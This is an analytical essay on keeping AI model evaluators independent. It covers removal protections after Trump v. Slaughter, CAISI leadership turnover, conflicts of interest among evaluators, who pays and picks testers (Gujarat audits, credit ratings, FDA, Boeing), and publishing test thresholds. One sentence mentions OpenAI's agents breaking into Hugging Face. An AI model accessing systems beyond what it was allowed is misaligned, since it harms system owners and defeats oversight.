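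The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had two layers of protection from removal. The SEC could remove board members only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause too. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court found that this put the board too far out of the president's reach. It struck down the protection for board members but let the board keep operating. The SEC has been able to fire board members at will since then, and it removed the chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of president. An AI body under SEC supervision, which the Trump administration considered in July, could easily have ended up with the same arrangement.

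In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority held that all of this is executive power. It reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it. The majority also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause.

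The Federal Reserve is the main exception. DLA Piper (2026) explains that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 on the same day, the Court refused the government's request for a stay because it thought the Federal Reserve did not exercise executive power. The Court's reasoning was largely historical, going back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and an AI testing body has no such predecessors.

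### The democratic objection

The majority's case against protected officials is about democracy as well as constitutional history. Voters elect a president, who answers for the government. If the president cannot dismiss an official, voters who dislike the official's decisions no longer know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Chief Justice John Roberts adds that protected agencies do not escape politics, because they tend to rely on Congress instead. He cites a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenters. Gorsuch makes a similar point about expertise, noting that Humphrey, supposedly a neutral specialist, was a party loyalist.

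In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepts that accountability matters but argues that stability and impartiality are also constitutional values. A president keeps plenty of influence over a protected agency through appointments and the budget, and the FTC's priorities clearly changed from one administration to the next. Removal protection only stops a president from using an agency to punish enemies and do favours for allies. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shares some of this concern. A company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but now it could face several agencies acting together.

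For AI testing, the objection is strong when applied to deciding how much risk the country should accept, because that decision weighs lives against economic growth and military advantage, and voters have a good claim to control it. The objection is weak when applied to finding out what a model can do. Voters gain nothing from a president's power to fire someone for reporting a true result, and they may lose the information they need to judge the president's decision.

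### What protection a new American body could still have

Under *Slaughter*, the more power a federal body has over developers, the less protection its leaders can have against dismissal. If it can block a release, impose a fine or write binding rules, the president can almost certainly dismiss them at will. The Court left some room to protect the leaders of bodies that only investigate and inform in support of Congress. One such body is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, which the president cannot end alone. A testing office of this kind could publish its findings but could not order anyone to act on them. According to National Law Review, the ruling is so broad that it leaves little room for such bodies.

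The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several things that Congress can still do:

- The Senate can have a say over appointments, which would make it harder to install an obvious loyalist.
- A quorum rule can stop a board from acting when too many seats are empty.
- A supermajority rule can require at least one vote from the minority party.
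- Congress can prescribe procedures. In AI testing, these might include a deadline for publishing results, or written reasons whenever a political appointee overrules the testers.

None of these measures prevents a dismissal. Under quorum and supermajority rules, a president who fires the other party's members may paralyse the board instead of taking it over. Whether that protects the public depends on whether developers can release models while the board is paralysed. If they need the board's approval, releases stop, and the companies themselves will demand new members. If they can release a model unless the board objects, every model gets through. The American review of 2026 was of the second kind on paper, so a quorum rule could have made things worse.

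State bodies are another option, because the ruling concerns the president's control over federal officials. A state legislature can protect its own testers as far as the state's constitution allows, but federal policy may still interfere. Within days of the ruling, the FTC asserted in a statement on AI that its main statute could override some state AI laws, while admitting that the statute has no express words to that effect (Branch, 2026, *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*). The commissioners who issued the statement serve at the president's pleasure, though the timing doesn't prove that the White House dictated it.

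Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, proposes protecting the fact-finding from political interference instead of trying to protect regulators. Government would still make the decisions, but CAISI would share the testing with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that government licenses to check developers against its safety goals. Freedman argues that with several testers, no administration could suppress an unwelcome result. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, and so has a stake in the idea.

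A reader replied that the Commerce Department had just made Anthropic withdraw two models over a single reported weakness that the company called minor, and would not have waited for any IVO's opinion. The reader added that law and liability back financial auditors' independence, while Freedman offers IVOs only a good reputation. The reader is right that measurement cannot restrain a government that ignores it, but a public measurement would at least have let outsiders judge who was right about the weakness, which nobody settled in public. Somebody also has to accredit the IVOs, and if that is a federal official whom the president can dismiss, the government can still pressure them through their licences.

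Gadinis offers accounting as a model for a private body. The International Accounting Standards Committee started in 1973 as something like a professional club. The SEC would not recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed, so in 2001 its board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a single power, a veto over who sits on the board. Several governments share the veto, so no single president can use it to fill the board with friends. But the committee changed only because it wanted the SEC to recognise its rules, and so far no one has put similar pressure on the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

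### CAISI, the UK institute and METR

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but the choice lasted less than a week. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a harsher account from the Washington Post, in which Burns had to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

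Burns had a real conflict of interest after working at Anthropic since December 2024, and the director of a testing body can't easily sit out the work on one of its most important developers. A written rule could have dealt with that openly, by requiring Burns to sell any shares and leave Anthropic's models to a deputy for a year, or by barring recent employees of any developer from the top job. But the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed the dismissal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If they are right, the dismissal was a form of political control, even though it looked like protection from a developer's influence.

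Fall had no such history. He came from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall. Whichever version is true, neither man had a fixed term or any protection from dismissal. Kahn (2026) adds in *A FINRA for AI?* that CAISI was thought to have lost influence in a power struggle inside the administration. Khanna also asked about reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models. If true, that would be a serious problem for Freedman's plan, which relies on CAISI to publish its findings.

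Britain's AI Security Institute has been more stable, but its leaders' jobs are no better protected. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new posts without stating a fixed term or grounds for removal. Leung's dual role probably helped the institute get heard in government. But it also meant that someone responsible for measuring risk was advising on policies to attract AI investment, which is awkward if a test result threatens a deal.

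Britain could fix this more easily than the United States, because Parliament is free to protect any official. It has done so for the leaders of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the forecasts behind the government's budgets. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss them. Like an AI testing body, the office produces technical findings that ministers may not welcome and leaves the decisions to them.

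The dispute over METR in September concerned its staff's personal and professional ties. The non-profit had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Some critics also objected to its staff's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long worried about AI. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

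The answer about funding is relevant to METR as an organisation but not to a marriage. The answer about timing is better but incomplete. The ethics rules for US federal staff, which do not bind METR, cover a spouse who is seeking a position as well as one who already holds it. By that standard, the important date is when Christiano and the foundation began to talk. Nobody has produced evidence that the marriage affected the findings. METR could address similar complaints in future by disclosing such ties when an investigation starts and having someone without them check the conclusions.

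### Would enough qualified people be left?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. The companies have an interest in saying so, but a ban on everyone who has worked in the industry would probably exclude many of the best testers.

Recusal excludes far fewer testers than a ban on hiring recent developer employees. Suppose a body employs 30 testers, ten from each of the three largest developers. If it bars them from testing their former employer's models for two years, 20 testers can still work on each company's models. If it refuses to employ anyone who has worked for a developer in the past two years, it might lose all 30. Recusal is less practical for a director, who has to make decisions about every model. Strict hiring rules therefore make most sense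 for leadership posts, because there are few to fill and the candidates don't have to be the best at breaking models.

Pham-Kanter's results suggest another way to widen the pool. FDA advisers with ties to several competing companies did not vote noticeably differently from advisers with no ties. Someone who has worked at both OpenAI and Google may likewise be a safer judge of either company's model than someone who has worked at only one. Choosing such people would not help when the body writes its rules, since all developers might want lenient ones.

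In 2007 Congress limited how often the FDA could waive its conflict-of-interest rules for experts on its committees, but it dropped the limit in 2012 after complaints that the committees had become hard to fill. A testing body will need waivers too, especially for people with rare skills such as designing tests for biological weapons. It can keep waivers from becoming routine by publishing each one with the person's name, their conflict of interest and the reason nobody else could do the job.

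## Who pays the testers and who chooses them

The company being tested often funds the evaluator, chooses it, and can withhold its next contract. People who doubt an evaluator's independence usually combine these three powers when they ask who pays it, but the law can assign the powers to different parties.

Funders control how much testing is done, and they can cut the budget without interfering with any single report. Those who choose the evaluator can shop around for a lenient one, which gives evaluators a reason to become known for leniency. Anyone who can withhold the next contract can also pressure an evaluator during its current work, even if someone else chose it for the first job. In AI, evaluators may depend on developers for future access rather than money, so even an evaluator that takes no funding from frontier developers, such as METR, can feel this pressure.

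| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who picks the tester | Who can withhold future work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, under the old rules | The factory | The factory | The factory |
| The same audits during a field experiment | A central pool | Researchers, at random | Researchers and the state regulator |
| Credit ratings | The company selling the bonds | The same company | The same company |
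| US drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | The FDA | No single company, but Congress must renew the fees every five years |
| Aircraft approvals by Boeing's own staff, before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, as their employer |

Many AI evaluators are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Philanthropy is an alternative source of funding, though donors have interests too. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its donors included Fathom, which promotes independent verification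 organizations (IVOs), and the AI Underwriting Company, whose insurance business could benefit if audits became routine.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral, non-industry funders pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for testing infrastructure that every evaluator could share. This would stop developers from buying influence over the rules. But if the neutral funding comes from the government, the government can withdraw it.

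### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate and have its reports for other plants declared void.

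But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the board hardly checked the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 of them under the old rules for two years, and put the other 233 under new ones:

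1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
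4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

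The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from better auditors signing up.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also emitted less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, gives this reduction as 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

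This is probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the board's inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 1.5 times over, it did so less than 10% of the time.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have contributed, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the auditor's work, and auditors known to be lenient would still attract customers if plants could choose their own.

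They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. The board approved similar rules for its permanent scheme in 2012 and brought them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of development research that had supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so plants no longer choose them and officials have no say in who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, so the state did not have to find anyone else to pay.

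### What carries over to AI evaluators

Random assignment needs a large pool of testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk, so a lottery would keep picking the same few. An outside body could still choose the tester, even from only two candidates, and most of the benefit comes from taking that choice away from the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would in frontier AI. If neither side could end a three-year assignment early, the developer would also lose its control over the next contract.

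When there are few evaluators, each one is hard to replace and has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can encourage honest work even when clients do the hiring, but they add that recent American experience shows reputation alone is not enough.

Central payment carries over easily to AI testing, for example through a fund financed by a levy on all frontier developers. Flat fees carry over less well because, unlike measuring a factory's emissions, searching for a model's dangerous abilities has no defined end, so an evaluator on a flat fee profits more by stopping early. The fund could instead pay for a set number of expert hours and a set amount of computing power.

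Re-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to copy in AI testing. In Gujarat, auditors and re-checkers measured the same thing with the same equipment. Two AI testing teams can honestly reach different results because one wrote better prompts or because the developer updated the model between tests. The second team would need an unchanged copy of the model, and even then the results might differ only because that team was more skilled.

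A testing body could also test its evaluators by occasionally giving them a model in which it has hidden a dangerous ability and seeing who finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that recommends a similar check, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Accuracy bonuses would be fair in such cases because the body knows the right answer, whereas an evaluator that finds nothing in an ordinary model may be right.

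### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for about four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors for ratings of the same bonds.

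*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the higher ratings. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, but it occurred in the bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, those whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

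*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same change. Agencies that charged issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to those that charged investors, possibly because issuers share more private information with agencies they hire. Developers might likewise give more access to evaluators they choose, so a rule against developers hiring their own evaluators should also give whoever does the testing a legal right of access.

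The harm was much clearer before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit rating agencies understated the risks of complex securities. In the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* (2023), a commissioner recalled that official reviews partly blamed conflicts of interest. Fear of losing business seems to have mattered. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared how an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency rated the same companies. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

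In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront for ratings. That made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over an unwelcome rating, but the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

Congress tried to deal with the choice of agency in 2010. The Franken amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study a system in which an outside body would assign an agency to each complex security. The SEC then had to create such a system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", according to the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020). Those words left room to do nothing:

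- In December 2012, about five months late, the SEC published a study that compared three options and recommended a roundtable, as the law firm Orrick summarised it.
- The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013.
- An SEC advisory committee looked at assignment again in 2019 and 2020 and declined to recommend it, according to the Structured Finance Association (2021), an industry group.
- In June 2023 the SEC still had a rule on the conflict of interest on its agenda.

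An AI law that left assignment to a regulator's later judgement could easily end the same way. Assignment also has a possible drawback, which Congress asked the SEC to examine. If the government picks the rating agency, investors may assume that the government stands behind the rating and take less care themselves. The public might similarly treat a passing result from an assigned AI evaluator as an official guarantee.

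### Drug-review fees and deadlines

Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their new medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't choose its reviewers or go to a rival agency. This means no single company can punish the FDA for a rejection. The fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human medicines. They paid for many more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved in the decade after the act.

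The industry does have influence as a group. The fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the fees and its review deadlines with industry representatives. Under the resulting agreements, the FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within about ten months and on urgent ones within six.

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the definition of capture with Moss, and two other colleagues studied the effect of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They found that approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

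FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and others also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The deadlines that came with the fees are the more likely cause of these problems. The studies don't show that the fees themselves made reviewers lenient.

The American voluntary review of AI models also has a time limit, of 30 days. A testing body that depends on fees will probably have to promise quick results in return. It could protect itself by publishing a list of the tests it didn't finish, so that nobody mistakes a rushed review for a complete one.

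### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected, paid and supervised its own unit of these employees.

Boeing's 737 MAX included flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not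 tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they felt undue pressure.

The FAA might have missed the danger even if its own engineers had done the work, because it relied on Boeing for information. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. An AI developer can mislead an evaluator it neither pays nor chooses in the same way if the evaluator sees only the documents the developer provides.

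The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each company employee who does checks on the agency's behalf. These employees can contact FAA advisers directly, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. But Boeing still employs the people who check its aircraft. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder, although managers could still retaliate through salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first.

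A developer's internal safety team is in a similar position to Boeing's authorised employees. A testing body with few staff will be tempted to rely on the team's results. It should at least repeat a random sample of the tests itself, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### The case for licensed private evaluators

If governments can't hire enough experts and companies can't be left to check themselves, a licensed private market is an obvious alternative. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that AI governance has two deficits. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements that keep up with AI. Leaving those requirements to industry standards groups is faster, but it lets unelected people decide how to weigh innovation against safety.

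Their solution is for the government to set an outcome, such as an acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to private regulators. The government licenses these regulators, audits them against the outcome, and makes companies buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, perhaps including AI tools that monitor a company's systems automatically. One regulator could hold licences in several countries, which might help where governments can't agree on shared rules. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

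Ball proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that met a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. The government could license several of these bodies so that their approaches compete. Ball would certify whole companies instead of individual models, because developers now adjust their models almost weekly. Fathom puts more emphasis on the product. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, it compares an IVO's work to a crash test.

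Outcome targets suit car accidents better than catastrophes. A government can count crashes per million miles and drop a private regulator whose clients crash too often. But it can't judge an IVO by counting engineered pandemics, because even one would be unacceptable. It would have to judge the IVO's methods, which takes expertise that governments are assumed to lack. The case for IVOs therefore depends on whether checking an evaluator's work is much easier than doing it. Checking is probably much easier when it relies on planted abilities or repeated samples, but it may not be when the government has to decide whether the evaluator looked for the right dangers.

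### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

Private evaluators also need a reason to do expensive work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators choose between thorough and superficial testing. AI companies see that choice, then decide whether to develop safely or cut corners to get to market first. A flat government payment to every regulator doesn't help if the government can't tell thorough testing from superficial testing, because superficial testing is still cheaper.

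Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can discourage thorough testing. Suppose thorough testing costs 1 unit more per company than superficial testing, and companies behave safely only when the testing is thorough. A thorough regulator then has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty to cover the extra cost. A superficial regulator catches nobody either, but it avoids that cost and ends up 1 unit per company better off.

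Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator a fee, *g*, unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. In the same example, the thorough regulator ends up with *g* − 1 and the superficial one gets nothing. Thorough work is therefore more profitable as long as *g* is more than 1.

This simple version assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a fraction *q* of them, the superficial regulator keeps *g*(1 − *q*) on average, and thorough work pays only if *g* × *q* is more than 1. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the fee has to be more than ten times the extra cost of thorough work. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor the AI market well, and warn that generous payments can also lead to overregulation. Their model matches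 companies with regulators, so it mostly leaves out the risk that a company will seek a lenient regulator.

### Would developers hire their own referees?

Under the leading American proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An IVO with a reputation for strictness could then lose customers to a more lenient one, which is the main objection in the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

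The threat of losing a licence only works if somebody regularly checks the IVO's reports. A government could revoke the licence after a careless certification and cancel the IVO's other certificates too, so even its clients would want it to be careful. But Gujarat already had this rule for its auditors, and they filed false reports anyway.

A better answer is that IVOs don't have to work for the developers they check. The government could license them, assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. The objection would then apply to particular bills, not to IVOs in general.

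However, Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods, and an IVO whose clients are assigned to it has less reason to innovate. The government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to the IVOs that do best on re-checks and planted abilities. IVOs would then compete to find problems, whereas developers who choose their own evaluators may prefer ones that are quick, cheap and agreeable.

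### Insurance as a substitute

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers pay claims out of their own capital, so they have a financial reason to assess a developer's risks honestly. The insurer could also hire the evaluators, who would then depend on it for their next contract. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would risk losing money on claims.

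Insurers already act as private regulators in other markets, according to another article from the Institute for Law & AI. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and devices that record how people drive. Safer customers make fewer claims, which lets an insurer cut its prices and attract more business.

Insurers are pulling back from covering AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the biggest problem is that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built a good way to verify their customers' security. Fortune (2026) points out that nobody outside the frontier companies can tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. Insurers would therefore need something like IVOs before they could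 price the risk. Defenders of insurance can reply that compulsory cover would create demand for such evaluators, and that insurers would be better customers for them than developers would be.

A more serious difficulty is that insurers have little financial reason to worry about losses above what a policy covers. If a policy covers $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer bears only 1% of the damage. A law could require developers to share losses above the insured amount, as American law does for the owners of nuclear reactors. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other, but even their combined wealth might not cover the worst cases.

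Insurance also works only for harms that somebody can sue over. Ball's plan would protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse, which includes many of the biological and cyber attacks that testers worry about most. If legislators adopted both ideas, insurers would lose much of their reason to check developers. Legislators could instead keep victims' right to sue, give certified developers cheaper insurance, and let the insurer choose the IVO.

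## Published methods and secret tests

An evaluator that no developer pays can still favour one company if nobody outside can see how it reaches its results. Publishing its methods makes favouritism easier to spot, but if it publishes too much, developers can learn how to pass the tests.

A testing criterion is reviewable if outsiders can tell before the test what the testing body will measure, where the threshold is, and how the body will treat uncertainty in the score. They must also be able to tell afterwards why the body reached its decision. A ban on models that are "too capable" at hacking meets none of these conditions. A numerical threshold is much better, but many thresholds don't specify how to treat uncertainty, even though this can decide the outcome.

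### A threshold of 20%

Suppose a model counts as frontier if it solves at least 40 of 200 tasks, or 20%. One developer's model has a true success rate of 17%, which is the share it would solve from an endless supply of similar tasks. It solves 34 of the 200 on average, and chance gives its score a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.17 × 0.83), or about 5.3 tasks. A score of 40 is slightly more than one standard deviation above average, so the model reaches the threshold about 15% of the time.

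If the body repeats the test every quarter with new tasks, the model has about a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of crossing the line at least once in a year. Its developer would then take on a frontier developer's duties, even though the model never belonged in that class.

A published rule on uncertainty can change this a lot. The table compares four possible rules and adds a model whose true rate, 23%, is above the line.

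| Rule | 17% model counts as frontier at some point in the year | 23% model counts after the first quarter | 23% model counts by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 tasks, no retest | 48% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 50 of 200 tasks, no retest | 1% | 28% | 72% |
| 40 of 200, confirmed by 40 of 200 new tasks | 9% | 75% | Over 99% |
| 160 of 800, adding up four quarters | 1.5% | No result yet | 98% |

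Raising the threshold to 50 tasks protects the weaker model, but the stronger one then falls below it in almost three out of four tests. Retesting immediately works much better. Adding up the whole year's results is the most accurate method, but it is far too slow for a model due for release next month.

The right rule also depends on which mistake is worse. If crossing the line only means more paperwork, a false alarm may matter as much as a miss. In a test of whether a model can help someone work with pathogens, a miss is far worse, so the body might lower the line to 31 tasks. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would then be missed only about 4% of the time, but the 17% model would cross the line in roughly three tests out of four.

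If the body has no published rule on retests, it can retest a favoured developer's model after a bad score and let a rival's bad score stand. Developers can also exploit a vague rule. The 23% model scores below 40 in about 14% of tests, so a developer that could ask for five attempts and submit the lowest score would have about an even chance of escaping with a score below 40. The body therefore has to publish in advance how many retests it will run and how it will combine the scores.

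These figures are also accurate only if each task is an independent trial. If 50 of the tasks depend on the same hacking technique, a model that happens to have learned it gains many points at once, and luck affects the score more than the table shows. The Council on Foreign Relations article objects that nobody reports the uncertainty in AI test results.

### What to publish and what to hold back

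Most of the information outsiders need to check a threshold reveals little that should stay secret. Material that is harder to publish makes up a smaller share of what a testing body holds.

| Who sees it | Material |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Test protocols, thresholds, scoring rules, error rates, reasons for decisions, and old questions that are safe to release |
| Vetted reviewers | Full reports, records of test runs, the developer's safety documents, and old questions that are too dangerous to release |
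| Only staff who need it | Questions still in use, working instructions for an attack or a pathogen, and trade secrets such as training methods |

The questions still in use form a held-out test, which developers never see and so cannot train their models to pass. Such tests can leak, as the audit regulator's inspection lists leaked to KPMG. They also become less useful as staff leave and models improve. Publishing the old questions after they are retired lets outsiders judge whether they measured what the testing body claimed.

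### The argument over bank stress tests

Bank regulators have argued over this problem for years. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models and each bank's data to estimate how much the largest banks would lose in an imaginary severe recession. It publishes the scenario and each bank's result. Since 2020 the estimated loss has helped determine how much capital the bank must hold. The Fed described the models in yearly documents but did not publish them in full.

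In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) argued against fully disclosing the Fed's stress tests, which he compared to handing out the questions before an exam. In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn they would have given little protection, because they would have become too expensive to renew.

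The example only partly supports Barr. Banks gamed the tests without the full models because they could roughly guess the next scenario. Secrecy was not enough to prevent this, and supervisors ended it by noticing what the banks were doing. But a bank with the exact equations could identify which of its assets have risks that the models underestimate, and buy more of them.

Barr's other objection is more directly about capture. If the Fed asks for comments on its models, banks will complain about the parts that overstate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understate them. If the Fed accepts valid complaints every year, the test gets steadily weaker, even if every change is reasonable. Developers commenting on an AI test would have the same incentive. To counter this, a testing body could pay independent scientists to look for dangers its tests miss.

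Publication can also make a test rigid. Before 2008 a US regulator ran a fully disclosed stress test on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) write in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* that it "failed spectacularly". In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, they explain that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force. The test's scenario was also too mild. Secret models can become outdated too, but requiring a public consultation for every change slows updates, which worries Barr.

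The banks replied that a test with legal consequences is a rule, and they were entitled to see and criticise it. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, argued in 2024 that fears that banks would game the tests were misplaced or greatly overstated. That December, it and other trade groups sued the Fed. Both sides paused the case in May 2025 after the Fed promised to disclose its models, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

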